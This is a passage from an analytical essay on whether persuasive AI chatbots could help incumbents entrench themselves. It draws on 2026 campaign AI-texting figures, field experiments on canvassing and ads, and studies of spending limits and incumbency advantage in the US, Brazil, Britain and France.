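Running the model accounted for only 5 cents of this $3.68 price, so a free model would have lowered it by less than 2%. The rest went toward getting people's attention, which is unlikely to get cheaper as more campaigns compete for it. As AI prices fall, a poor campaign may therefore be able to use the same chatbot as a rich one but still reach fewer voters.

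Campaigns have also used text messages to start conversations. If each text costs 3 cents (an assumed price) and 1% of recipients reply, a conversation costs $3, about as much as it did through Meta.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and that AI takes over when the voter replies. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Convos, a company founded in 2025, sets up assistants that answer voters' questions using the candidate's biography, policies and events, which the campaign supplies. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, says the assistant replies within 30 seconds in any language. He told Deseret News (2026) that voters can keep texting questions to the same number for the rest of the campaign.

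Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number. Nobody has a full list of users, partly because many candidates don't want publicity. Ace Parsi, the Democratic challenger in West Virginia, spoke openly about using chatbots. He had drafted a proposal to block data centers without local support, and he told CBS News that using chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He hoped they would help voters feel "seen and listened to."

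Some sellers of ordinary political texting refuse to offer AI conversations. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive campaigns, told NPR that a bot speaking for a candidate might give false information or say something horrific. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that chatbots could make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Such caution may have reduced the number of voters Democrats reach. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in campaign technology for the left, cites consultants' data in which Republicans are about 20 percentage points ahead in adopting AI of all kinds.

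Whether voters are told they are talking to an AI depends on the state and the vendor. North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. Convos encourages its clients to disclose this everywhere. Its co-founder, Andrew Missey, says some people are more willing to reply, and have longer conversations, when they know they are talking to an AI, though he admits the evidence is anecdotal.

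### Reply rates of about 1%

The clearest figures come from the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One text introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant" and invited questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group said it wanted to help voters "make an informed decision," but its messages supported Taylor, who won easily.

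According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), Defend Our Courts said that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, a rate of about 0.9%. Deseret News also reports more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks.

Vendors advertise higher rates, but their other figures also imply a rate of about 1%. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, who gave NPR the 5–10% response rate, also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. The difference may come from people who received several texts or who replied only to ask the company to stop. Subtext claims a peak response rate of 4.77% for a product it built with the AI company Akillion and says this is nearly five times the industry standard, which would put the standard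 at about 1%.

According to Santalucia, only 10–20% of respondents exchange ten or more texts. If 1% of 100,000 recipients reply, 100 to 200 people would have conversations nearly as long as those in the persuasion experiments.

The AI assistant's reach was similar to that of a well-organized human campaign. The Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) reports that in Wisconsin's 2025 court election, the party's campaigners knocked on more than 29,000 doors, attempted over 190,000 calls and sent about 407,000 texts. They identified more than 15,000 supporters of the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, though identifying a supporter is not the same as persuading someone.

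Reply rates could also fall as AI texting spreads. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Apple now offers filters that keep some political texts out of users' main inboxes. A rich campaign can text the same people again, but doing so may only annoy them.

AI might extend a campaign's reach more by lowering the cost of human contact than by holding conversations itself. Higher Ground Labs describes a California congressional campaign whose two engineers built their own software for canvassing and phone calls. The campaign knocked on over 500,000 doors and made 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. A challenger with many volunteers could gain more from such software than an incumbent with few.

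### The missing field experiment

Nobody appears to have published a randomized test of whether a campaign's AI conversations changed votes in a real election. The large effects in survey experiments and the low reply rates in the field therefore come from different groups of people. Those who reply to a political text may be unusually curious, already committed, or bored, and an AI conversation would affect each of these groups differently.

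None of the closest studies measured actual contact between a campaign's AI and voters. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about an issue on which they disagreed with the campaign. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment that tested a nonpartisan voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Macdonald (2026) reports on three experiments that invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation to use a voting-advice chatbot. These experiments found large gains in knowledge but no effect on whether participants adopted a party affiliation.

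Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned about 7.1 million people to receive an ordinary text or no text before the 2018 midterms, then checked official records to see who had voted. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. If plain reminders had the same effect on 1.1 million known supporters, they would bring in 2,750 extra votes. If 10,000 AI conversations raised a candidate's share by 5 points, they would win over 500 people and add 1,000 votes to the margin. The texts would add almost three times as many votes to the margin, despite their smaller effect per person, because they don't need a reply and so can reach more people.

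The same design would be difficult to apply to AI persuasion. Official records show who voted but not for whom, so researchers would have to survey people. If 1% reply and the conversation has a 5-point effect, the average effect across everyone texted is 0.05 points. A simple comparison would need more than 15 million survey responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. But a campaign could wait until people reply, then randomly give some of them the persuasive assistant and others one that only answers questions about how to cast a ballot. About 1,600 survey responses in each group would then be enough. Defend Our Courts would have had enough replies for such a test if about a third of the people who replied had also answered a survey.

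### Who already has an audience

In the United States, incumbents aren't the only ones who can get voters' phone numbers. Defend Our Courts, which wasn't part of Taylor's campaign, texted over a million people. A lasting advantage is more likely to come from voters' replies. Subtext says its product adds every exchange to the person's voter file and uses the conversations to decide whom to target. A party or legislator that has run such a campaign would start the next one knowing who replies and what they care about. A first-time candidate would have to get those records from a party or collect their own.

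Governments, unlike challengers, can contact people through channels that are risky to ignore, such as tax notices and emergency alerts. If a ruling party put a persuasive assistant on the website where people claim benefits, it wouldn't need to pay $2 or $3 for each conversation, because people would already be using the site. Rules against campaigning with public resources could prevent this, but only where courts or regulators can enforce them against the government.

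Companies with popular assistants don't need to buy attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. In polling that Higher Ground Labs presented after California's 2026 primary, 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 62% planned to use Google search, which places AI-written answers above its results. Surveys cited by Stanford Impact Labs find that 10–15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. One California voter, faced with 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude for help.

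In the hypothetical district of 300,000, 15% is 45,000 voters, while 3,000 would reply if a campaign texted everyone. If one company's assistant served all 45,000 and had a hidden slant, it would move almost four times as many votes as the texting campaign, even with a quarter of the effect per conversation. In practice, several companies share these users, but Google's search audience is large enough that its AI answers could matter more than any one chatbot.

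What parties publish also affects these answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports a study that found chatbots presented the Republican economic message more coherently than the Democratic one. It suggests that models reproduce a party's argument better when campaign material, official records and news coverage all frame it the same way. Office-holders help produce official records, but some official sources are open to challengers too. During the California primary, chatbots constantly cited the secretary of state's page of candidate statements, but only one of the four candidates for governor whom practitioners tracked had submitted one.

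## What campaign spending and contact buy in votes

Researchers have measured for decades how many votes campaigns gain from advertisements, phone calls and doorstep visits. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI in a real election, so these older studies are the best guide to how much persuasive effects shrink outside survey experiments. They also show what happens when one candidate can buy much more persuasion than another.

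### Why the raw figures mislead

Popular candidates attract both money and votes, while candidates in trouble spend more to catch up, so raw figures on spending and votes can overstate or understate the effect of money. Suppose a senator spends $1 million against a weak opponent and wins 65% of the vote, then spends $5 million against a strong one and wins 52%. In a simple comparison, the extra $4 million would appear to have reduced the senator's vote share by 13 points.

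The political scientist Gary Jacobson found in 1978 that challengers in congressional elections gained more votes from their spending than incumbents did. In *The Impact of Campaign Finance Rules on Candidate Selection and Electoral Outcomes*, Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022) report that later American research found modest effects overall and larger ones for challengers. This supports the leveling view, since voters already know the incumbent and learn little from another advertisement. But the same pattern could appear even if money worked equally well for both. Donors give to challengers who have a chance, which makes challengers' spending look more effective than it is. Incumbents spend heavily when they are in trouble, so their spending looks less effective than it is.

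In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt tried to remove this bias by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Suppose a candidate's vote share V depends on spending S, on lasting qualities q such as charisma, and on luck e. Then in two elections

V₁ = βS₁ + q + e₁ and V₂ = βS₂ + q + e₂,

and subtracting one from the other gives

V₂ − V₁ = β(S₂ − S₁) + (e₂ − e₁).

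Comparing two races between the same candidates cancels out their lasting qualities and leaves β, the effect of spending. Levitt found that this effect was minimal for both challengers and incumbents. But the method can't remove changes between the two races, such as an incumbent's falling popularity. Voters also remember the challenger from the first race, so rematches are a poor test of how much money helps an unknown challenger.

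### Doorstep visits and phone calls

Field experiments avoid these problems because researchers decide at random whom a campaign contacts. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier studies with nine of their own, run with a national canvassing organization in 2015 and 2016. For contact within two months of a general election, the earlier studies suggest that campaigns persuade about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. They conclude that the best estimate of the effect is zero.

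With the new studies included, phone calls and doorstep visits had an average effect of 0.58 points, with an uncertainty range from −0.50 to 1.66. Canvassers in the new studies spoke to voters face to face, so poor reach doesn't explain this result. Rival campaigns didn't cancel the effect by replying either, since they didn't know which voters the researchers had picked. Kalla and Broockman think the reason is that by autumn most voters have heard everything about the candidates that they care to remember, and rely on the party label on the ballot for the rest.

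Contact works better where the ballot has no party labels. It moved votes by an average of 3.2 points on ballot measures and 4.5 points in primaries, though the range for primaries was −1.4 to 10.4. In Philadelphia's Democratic primary for mayor in 2015, canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left leaflets about two races, and the estimated effect was more than twice as large for a nonpartisan seat on the state supreme court as for governor. The Wisconsin court election in which Defend Our Courts used AI texting was also officially nonpartisan, so persuasion was more promising there than in a House race.

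Kalla and Broockman name two exceptions to their finding for general elections. In one, a campaign can persuade some voters when the opposing candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the campaign invests heavily in finding people who would object to it. One campaign used a preliminary survey to choose its targets, and its mail then moved them by 3.9 points, but most voters don't answer such surveys. AI could make this search cheaper, since a chatbot learns what a voter cares about during the conversation and can choose its argument accordingly, though voters would still have to reply.

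The other exception is contact long before an election, which often has an effect that doesn't last. In the 2016 Ohio Senate race, one organization's canvassers raised support for the Democratic candidate by about 6 points in late August and early September. The effect was gone by election day. When the organization repeated the canvassing in the autumn, it found no effect even immediately afterwards.

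In a general election, the effects of early persuasion fade, and campaigns that wait until the last minute to avoid this rarely persuade voters. A campaign using AI would face the same problem unless it could persuade people whom canvassers can't.

Comparing AI with canvassers gives a rough estimate of how the AI experiments translate into votes. In the paid conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues organized, professional canvassers moved opinions on policy by 6.9 points and AI moved them by 12.8. Real campaigners moved votes for candidates by 0.58 points, about a twelfth as much as the canvassers moved opinions. If AI's effect shrank in the same proportion, AI would move vote share by about 1.1 points among the people it talked to. That is close to the 1.3 points that the American experiment by Lin and colleagues implies for a campaign that has the only chatbot. The conversion is crude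 because the paid canvassers and the real campaigners worked in different countries on different tasks. Given the uncertainty in the field experiments alone, AI's effect could be anywhere from zero to about 3 points.

### Six weeks without political ads

A single doorstep visit is a small part of a campaign, so its effect may be a poor guide to the effect of the whole. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested something closer to a whole advertising campaign in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. They recruited about 63,000 users of the two platforms before the 2020 presidential election and removed all political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for the last six weeks. For another group of Facebook users, they removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using the campaigns' own data. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the study but could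 not block its publication.

Removing political ads for some Facebook users had no detectable effect on their turnout, donations, knowledge, opinions of the candidates or votes. Users who kept the ads saw an average of 23 a week. One reason for the lack of effect may be that most of the ads weren't meant to persuade. Among presidential ads on Facebook, 46% were for fundraising and only 26% were for persuasion. Campaigns showed them mainly to their own supporters, and independents saw the fewest.

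Ads with no detectable effect may still win a useful number of votes. Allcott and colleagues estimated how many net votes one side would gain from an extra $1,000 of Facebook advertising, counting a switch between candidates as two. Their central estimate is 14, with a range from about −2 to 30. An earlier study estimated that television ads buy about 6 votes per $1,000, or about $170 per vote. The results are therefore compatible with Facebook ads being anything from useless to five times as cost-effective as television ads.

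If the central estimate were right and held at a larger scale, $1 million would buy 14,000 net votes, more than Joe Biden's winning margin in Georgia that year, which was under 12,000. The advertising might also pay for itself, since the data are consistent with up to $2,208 in extra donations per $1,000 spent. A wealthy campaign would have good reason to buy such ads, even though a very large experiment could not show that they worked.

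At the earlier estimate of $32 to $49 per persuaded voter, newer chatbots would gain roughly 40 to 60 net votes per $1,000 if every persuaded person switched sides. That is more than the most favorable figure for Facebook ads, but the chatbot estimate comes from a question about college tuition, while Allcott and colleagues measured votes in a presidential race. They also caution that ads might have a larger effect earlier in the year, or in elections where voters know less about the candidates.

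### Larger effects in France and Britain

Studies outside the United States have found that campaign money buys more votes. Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte (2020), in *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, collected candidates' spending in French legislative elections since 1993 and British general elections since 1997. Each additional percentage point in a candidate's share of district spending, worth €500 to €1,000, was associated with an increase of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points in the candidate's vote share. At that rate, a candidate who went from 20% of the spending to 30% would gain 2 to 3 points for less than €10,000.

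To check whether the money caused the votes, they used a 1995 French law that banned donations from companies and other organizations. The ban first applied at the unexpected 1997 election. Candidates who had relied on company money had less to spend than party colleagues who hadn't, for reasons that had little to do with their popularity. These candidates also did worse at the polls, by about as much as the simpler comparisons predicted.

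Economists disagree about the size of the French effect. François, Visser and Wilner (2022), in *The petit effect of campaign spending on votes*, used finance reforms from the same period and found a small effect. Bekkouche and colleagues object that an earlier version of that work did not use candidates' dependence on company donations to isolate the change in spending. The objection is strong, because without that step candidates' popularity may still affect both money and votes, but it doesn't prove that the larger estimate is right.

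Bekkouche and colleagues find that each additional euro buys fewer votes than the one before, and they think this partly explains why American studies find smaller effects than they do in France and Britain. A voter may learn that a candidate exists from one leaflet but will learn nothing new from the twentieth. French and British candidates face spending limits and can't advertise on television, so many voters may know little about them. The researchers estimate that a vote cost between €2 and €93, depending on the party, country and year, well below the $170 for American television.

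The studies also measure different things. A field experiment adds one contact to a race in which both sides are already campaigning. Bekkouche and colleagues look at a candidate's share of total spending, which rises only if rivals don't match the candidate's increase. That is closer to unequal access to AI, and their findings suggest that persuasive AI would matter most when rivals lack it and voters know little about the candidates, and less in a presidential race in which both parties have chatbots.

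Extreme parties paid up to ten times as much per vote as mainstream parties, partly because of the stigma of voting for them. If AI persuasion works similarly, cheap chatbots would help an unknown candidate from an established party more than an insurgent movement that many voters distrust.

### Spending limits and unequal resources

Spotlight on Corruption's *Why we need stronger spending rules for political parties at elections* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Keith Ewing, who compares an election without spending limits to a race between a bicycle and a sports car. Spending limits are the closest analogue to narrowing a gap in access to persuasive AI, because they restrict how far a candidate can use an advantage in resources.

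Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, describe how this might work with a simple model. Candidate i has appeal aᵢ and spends xᵢ, and the chance of winning is

pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ).

Each candidate weighs that chance against the cost of raising the money. Suppose, with invented figures, that two equally appealing candidates each value the office at $900,000. Raising a dollar costs the incumbent $1 in money and effort but costs the challenger $2, perhaps because donors prefer people in office. Without a spending limit, the incumbent spends $200,000, the challenger spends $100,000, and the incumbent has a two-thirds chance of winning.

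A limit of $90,000 would bring both candidates' spending down to the same amount and make their chances equal. It would also attract a third candidate, for whom raising a dollar costs $4. Without the limit, this candidate would face $300,000 of spending and would not run. With it, spending about $21,000 would give this candidate a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is enough to make running worthwhile. In the model, looser limits therefore help candidates who raise money easily by letting them outspend their rivals and by keeping some rivals out of the race.

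### Brazilian mayors

Brazil limited spending on mayoral elections in 2015, after a corruption scandal. In each municipality, the limit was 70% of the most that any candidate had spent in 2012, or R$100,000 (about $30,000) if that was higher. Lawmakers then adjusted the 70% limits and the R$100,000 limit for inflation over different periods. As a result, the limit was R$108,039 where the biggest spender of 2012 had spent just under R$142,857, and about R$133,700 where that candidate had spent just over that amount. Nobody in 2012 could have known that this threshold would matter, so municipalities just below and just above it should otherwise be alike. Avis and colleagues compared them using regression discontinuity.

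| Result in 2016 | Lower limit | Higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending by the biggest spender | R$84,823 | R$95,036 |
| Eligible mayors who won re-election | 23% | 34% |
| Mayors who won, among those who ran again | 38% | 54% |

The lower limit also attracted about 9% more candidates, and the average candidate was 40% less wealthy. Under the higher limit, incumbents spent R$10,312 more, while their challengers together spent only R$1,108 more, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

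These are large effects for about $3,000 of extra spending by each incumbent. Fewer and poorer opponents may explain part of them. The estimates also apply only to municipalities near the line, and the effects might be smaller elsewhere. But the direction fits the model, and Avis and colleagues note that a study of Canadian elections also found that fewer candidates ran and incumbents spent more where limits were higher.

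Making mayors easier to remove did not noticeably improve government. In the published version of their study, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022) found no significant short-run gains in education or health where campaign spending limits were stricter.

### British seats since 1885

For *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, Fouirnaies (2016) gathered the spending reports of more than 58,000 British parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2010. Rural "county" seats originally had much higher spending limits than urban "borough" seats because traveling around them was expensive. As transport improved, Parliament narrowed the difference in a series of reforms. Fouirnaies compares how competition changed in the two kinds of seat after each reform, adjusting for the number of voters.

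In 2018 prices, raising the spending limit by £100,000 increased average spending by £43,000, reduced the number of candidates by about 0.4, and increased the incumbent's share of the vote by almost 15 points. The limit averaged only £38,000, so a more useful figure is about 1.5 points per £10,000. Part of this gain could come from better incumbents or weaker opponents. When Fouirnaies followed the same candidates before and after they held office, incumbents' electoral advantage grew by only about 2 points for each £100,000 added to the limit.

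The published study extends the data to 2019 and more than 70,000 candidates, and its online appendix, *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, contains many checks of the results. In several of them, £10,000 added about 0.8 points to the incumbent's vote share. When the comparison allowed each region to change in its own way between elections, the estimate fell to 0.35 points and was indistinguishable from zero. Adjusting for how competitive a seat had been also removed the effect on the personal incumbency advantage. The fall in the number of candidates was more consistent across the checks, so the British evidence is stronger on who runs than on how much incumbents gain.

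The limits on candidates' spending also exclude campaigning before the election is called, and a party's campaigning in a seat unless it names the candidate. A 2000 law introduced separate limits for national parties' campaigns. According to CEPR, a network of economists, candidates spent an average of 75% of their legal maximum between 1885 and 1911, but that share has since fallen to about a third.

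### Can money scare rivals away?

Fouirnaies suggests that the mere threat of spending may shape elections. If so, an incumbent could benefit from a large war chest without using it, and a study of actual spending would miss that benefit. An incumbent's persuasive AI system could similarly deter potential challengers who believe it is unbeatable, even if the system would win few votes.

Bekkouche and colleagues found the opposite in France. When an incumbent's spending rose for reasons unrelated to popularity, more challengers entered the race and spent more. Both results could be true, because a higher spending limit changes what every candidate expects to need, while one incumbent's extra spending may only provoke a response. By the same reasoning, a general belief that nobody can win without an expensive AI system would discourage newcomers more than the news that one legislator had bought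 one.

### When the state pays challengers back

A 1990 French law capped campaign spending in local districts with more than 9,000 inhabitants. From 1995, the state also repaid candidates in those districts for money they had put into their own campaigns, up to half of the spending limit, if they won more than 5% of the vote. Neither rule applied below the threshold, so Broberg and colleagues compared districts just above it with districts just below it.

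In elections to departmental councils, which run services such as social assistance, the rules cut incumbents' chance of re-election by 14.5 points. The previous runner-up's chance of winning rose by 5.2 points, and the chance that the winner had not run in the last race rose by 9.2 points. Incumbents were less likely to run again, and those who did were less likely to win.

The limits don't seem to have caused this. Broberg and colleagues found no effect in 1992 and 1994, when the limits applied but repayment had not yet begun, and few candidates were spending up to the limit. Once repayment started, the incumbents' competitors put more of their own money into their campaigns. This suggests that giving challengers access to persuasive AI could do more for competition than restricting what incumbents may use, at least where a lack of money holds challengers back.

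The same rules had no significant effect in municipal elections. Candidates there run on lists and can ask others on their list to contribute, so repayment may have mattered less to them.

### Limits that protect incumbents

American evidence gives more support to the view that restrictions hurt challengers. *Campaign Spending, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Campaign Finance Restrictions in Judicial Elections* examined state supreme court races from 1990 to 2004. Incumbents and challengers both gained less from each additional dollar, but challengers' returns fell more slowly, so rules that reduced spending hurt challengers more. The Public Affairs Council, a trade association, describes research on state legislatures that found full public financing and bans on independent corporate spending both helped incumbents. Broberg and colleagues cite other American studies that found more competition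 where candidates took public money, though candidates who accept it may differ from those who refuse.

The model of Avis and colleagues could reconcile much of this, because in it the effect of a spending limit depends on who is spending up to the limit. If the field of candidates stays the same, raising the limit helps those candidates and hurts the others. In Brazil, incumbents were better able to spend more when the limit was higher. But where a challenger is well funded but little known, and the incumbent already has publicity from holding office, a limit may stop the challenger from catching up. A ban on persuasive AI could likewise protect incumbents if challengers relied on AI more than incumbents did.

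### From campaign money to persuasive AI

In the same model, the access gap matters more than the power of the technology. The incumbent had a two-thirds chance of winning in the example without a limit. If AI halved the cost of campaigning for both candidates, each would spend twice as much and the incumbent's chance would stay at two-thirds. If it halved the cost for the incumbent alone, that chance would rise to 80%.

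In practice, an AI advantage would probably be smaller than this. Money pays for staff, travel, leaflets and advertising, whereas better AI improves only some of them. Most of the cost of an AI conversation goes toward getting a voter's attention, so two candidates with equal budgets but unequal chatbots would reach about as many voters, though one would have better messages. The studies of spending limits instead measure the effect of differences in how much campaigning candidates can pay for.

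Gaps in campaign money also tend to last longer than gaps in access to AI. A poor candidate may still be poor at the next election, and the gap between British county and borough spending limits lasted for decades, but a campaign that is behind in AI can usually get a comparable model within months. Evidence from spending limits may therefore overstate how long unequal access to AI would favor the same side.

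The analogy could understate the danger in other respects. Brazilian challengers had less money than incumbents, but they could still buy advertising. None of these studies included a candidate whom every seller refused to serve. They also offer no parallel to supplier control. A printer who accepts an order produces the same quality of leaflet for either party, and the candidate can check it before paying. A campaign that hires a chatbot can't easily tell whether the model argues as well for its side as for its opponent's.

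## Whether winning office makes the next win easier

A candidate who wins a close race because of better AI becomes entrenched only if holding office then helps them win again. Researchers have measured this advantage for ordinary incumbents, but not for any who won because of AI.

### What a narrow win is worth

From 1948 to 1998, the party that held a seat in the US House won it again about 90% of the time. Many of those districts favored the party anyway, so close races better show how much holding office helps. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Lee's finding that a party that narrowly wins a House seat is about 36 percentage points more likely to win the next election there than a party that narrowly loses. The winning party's share of the next vote is only 7 or 8 points higher.

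A small gap in votes can produce a large gap in the chance of winning because these districts are so evenly divided. Suppose, using invented figures, narrow winners average 54% of the vote in the next election, narrow losers average 46%, and other influences on the vote have a standard deviation of 8.5 points. The winners would then hold the seat 68% of the time and the losers would take it 32% of the time, a gap of 36 percentage points.

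This comparison counts the value of office twice. A party that narrowly wins has an incumbent at the next election, while a party that narrowly loses has to face one. Erikson and Titiunik (2015), in *Using Regression Discontinuity to Uncover the Personal Incumbency Advantage*, write the gap in vote share as

gap = 2 × (θ + σ),

where θ is what the incumbent gains directly from holding office and σ is what the incumbent gains because strong challengers decide not to run. They studied 399 House races outside the South and border states, from 1968 to 2008, in which no incumbent was running at first. The gap was 15.1 points, so holding office was worth about 7.6 points to the person who held it, with an uncertainty range from 4.9 to 11.1.

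The direct gain, θ, includes name recognition and help for constituents, such as sorting out a delayed benefit payment. Persuasive AI could increase θ if holding office gave a legislator better software or more contact with voters. It could also increase σ by scaring off challengers. The formula can't show how large each part is.

Erikson and Titiunik also leave the politician's own quality out of the personal advantage, along with any benefit to the party, such as a local organization that a retiring member passes on to the next candidate. Fouirnaies (2015), in *Essays on Campaign Finance and Political Power*, cites research that estimates this party benefit at zero in state legislatures, so legislators there seem to take their advantage with them when they retire. AI could change that, since a party could keep records of its conversations with voters, and a reward model trained on them,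 after the legislator left.

An incumbent may also win because voters want an experienced representative. Lee (2001), in *The Electoral Advantage to Incumbency and Voters' Valuation of Politicians' Experience*, simulated House elections with a model of individual voting and attributed about two-thirds of incumbents' apparent success to this preference. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but if it is roughly right, much of incumbents' success reflects a judgment that voters could reverse after a bad term.

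Losing also ends many political careers. Lee found that a narrow win made a candidate about 40 percentage points more likely to be the party's nominee at the next election, and about 45 percentage points more likely to run and win. A narrow loser who ran again with better AI might do well, but many never run again.

### Donors follow the winner

Money is the best-documented link between one win and the next. *The financial incumbency advantage* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2014) compared narrow winners and losers in US House and state legislative elections and found that winning raised a party's share of donations in the next race by 20 to 25 percentage points. A party that would have received 40% of the donations after a narrow loss would receive 60% to 65% after a narrow win.

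About two-thirds of the effect came from interest groups that give to legislators in return for access. The effect was strongest among heavily regulated industries, which have the most to gain from a legislator's attention. In another study in the same thesis, Fouirnaies followed state legislators before and after they became committee chairs. New chairs received more from the industries their committees oversaw, especially where committees could keep bills from reaching the full chamber.

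These studies show that office brings donations, but donations help incumbents win again only if they bring votes. If the French and British estimates of 0.2 to 0.3 points of vote share for each point of spending share applied in America, a 20-to-25-point gap in money would bring 4 to 7.5 points of the vote. That would explain at least half of the gap in votes that Lee found. If Steven Levitt was right that spending has a minimal effect in House races, the gap in money would explain almost none of the gap in votes.

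Fouirnaies and Hall found that incumbents' financial advantage was about the same for new and senior legislators, whereas a self-reinforcing loop should make it grow with each term. Winning seems to bring a fixed bonus that the incumbent has to win again at each election. The comparison may miss some growth, because senior legislators in close races may be unusually weak, and those whose advantage did grow may no longer face close races.

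### The decline since 2010

The bonus has also shrunk. Myers, Silfa and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?*, using more than 86,000 general elections, including races for Congress from 1980 to 2022 and for state offices from 2000 to 2022. They separated donations from individuals and donations from corporate political action committees (PACs), which collect money and give it to candidates.

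| Effect of a narrow win on the party's share at the next election | Congress, up to 2010 | Congress, after 2010 | State legislatures, up to 2010 | State legislatures, after 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All donations | 24 points | 15 points | 23 points | 17 points |
| Donations from individuals | 14 points | 3 points | 15 points | 7 points |
| Donations from corporate PACs | 49 points | 65 points | 50 points | 52 points |
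| Votes | 11 points | 5 points | 11 points | 6 points |

Across all the offices studied, incumbents' financial advantage fell by 25–50%. People who gave less than $200 account for much of the change. A narrow win used to raise a party's share of donations from this group by about 18 percentage points, but now raises it by about 3, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who made at least ten donations still favor incumbents almost as strongly as before.

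In Congress, corporate PACs favored incumbents more after 2010 than before, unlike individual donors, and so did eight of the ten industries that Myers and colleagues examined. The size of this increase is less certain than the size of the fall among individuals. When Myers and colleagues used a different statistical method and combined all offices, the corporate figure was about 46 points in both periods. Corporate PACs strongly favor incumbents on either estimate.

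Myers and colleagues link the decline among individual donors to partisanship. Donors who care mainly about which party controls Congress have little reason to prefer a sitting member to a challenger from their own party. In *Mobile Broadband and the Decline of Incumbency Advantage*, Guriev, Melnikov and colleagues (2025) estimate that incumbents' vote advantage in congressional elections dropped from about 10 points to 3, mainly because of mobile broadband. Voters learned more about both candidates and came to disapprove more of incumbents, and challengers raised more money. The two explanations are compatible, since mobile broadband may have helped to spread partisan news.

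Mobile broadband, like Twitter, seems to have helped candidates whom voters didn't know, so new communications technology doesn't necessarily favor people in office. But phone companies didn't choose which candidates' messages to carry. The comparison therefore works better for an AI assistant that answers questions about both candidates evenhandedly, and it fails if a supplier or government slants the answers.

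### Buying AI and being given it

If campaigns buy AI with donations, holding office seems to do little to help a politician get better AI. Small donors no longer favor incumbents much, and a capable model costs little compared with the rest of a campaign. Corporate PAC money could still help incumbents pay for the expensive parts of AI persuasion, such as getting voters' attention or collecting records of persuasive conversations.

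Holding office could be a much bigger advantage in the next election if AI companies chose which candidates to help. An AI company facing regulation has the same reason to please a committee chair as an energy firm does. It could give the chair's campaign early access to a new model, or lend engineers to adapt it. American law restricts the free services that companies can give federal candidates, but this kind of help is harder to value than a check.

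Corporate PAC donations give a rough idea of how lopsided such favors might be. If the 65-point gap in Congress is symmetrical, a party gets about 82% of corporate PAC money in a district it narrowly won and 18% in one it narrowly lost. If AI companies granted access in the same proportions, most challengers would get very little.

Even so, companies would do those favors for whoever held office. Corporate PACs give to incumbents of both parties, and a challenger who wins becomes an incumbent they want to please, so the favors wouldn't entrench either party. They would protect the companies more reliably than the politicians, because whoever won would owe the companies something.

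A company that favored one party would be more dangerous, but it would also risk having an enemy in office if the other party won, a risk that corporate PACs avoid. That risk would shrink as the favored party became harder to remove, so a company might abandon neutrality when electoral competition most depended on it.

### Where office is a handicap

Outside rich democracies, winning often makes the next win harder. Descamps and colleagues collected 94 estimates from 58 studies in 29 countries, all based on close elections for local offices or individual parliamentary seats. In OECD countries, most of which are rich democracies, a narrow win raised a party's chance of winning the next election by an average of 14 percentage points, while elsewhere it lowered the chance by an average of 5 points.

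The advantage was smaller or negative in poorer and more corrupt countries. One explanation is that where corruption is common, voters assume that anyone in office has become corrupt, so they vote incumbents out. Politicians who expect to lose then have a reason to take what they can while in office, which confirms the voters' suspicion. The pattern across countries fits this account but can't prove it, because poverty, corruption and weak democracy tend to occur together.

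Electoral rules may also affect whether incumbents have an advantage. Descamps and colleagues cite research on Japan, where voters in districts with several seats could choose among candidates from the same party. Voters who disliked an incumbent could switch to a similar politician without changing parties, which may explain why incumbents there had no advantage.

These incumbents had public money to spend and easy access to publicity, yet holding office still hurt their chances of winning again. Persuasive AI would have to overcome that disadvantage before it could entrench them. Using it to convince voters that the incumbent was honest might be enough, but using it to answer policy questions better probably wouldn't.

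### National governments after their term ends

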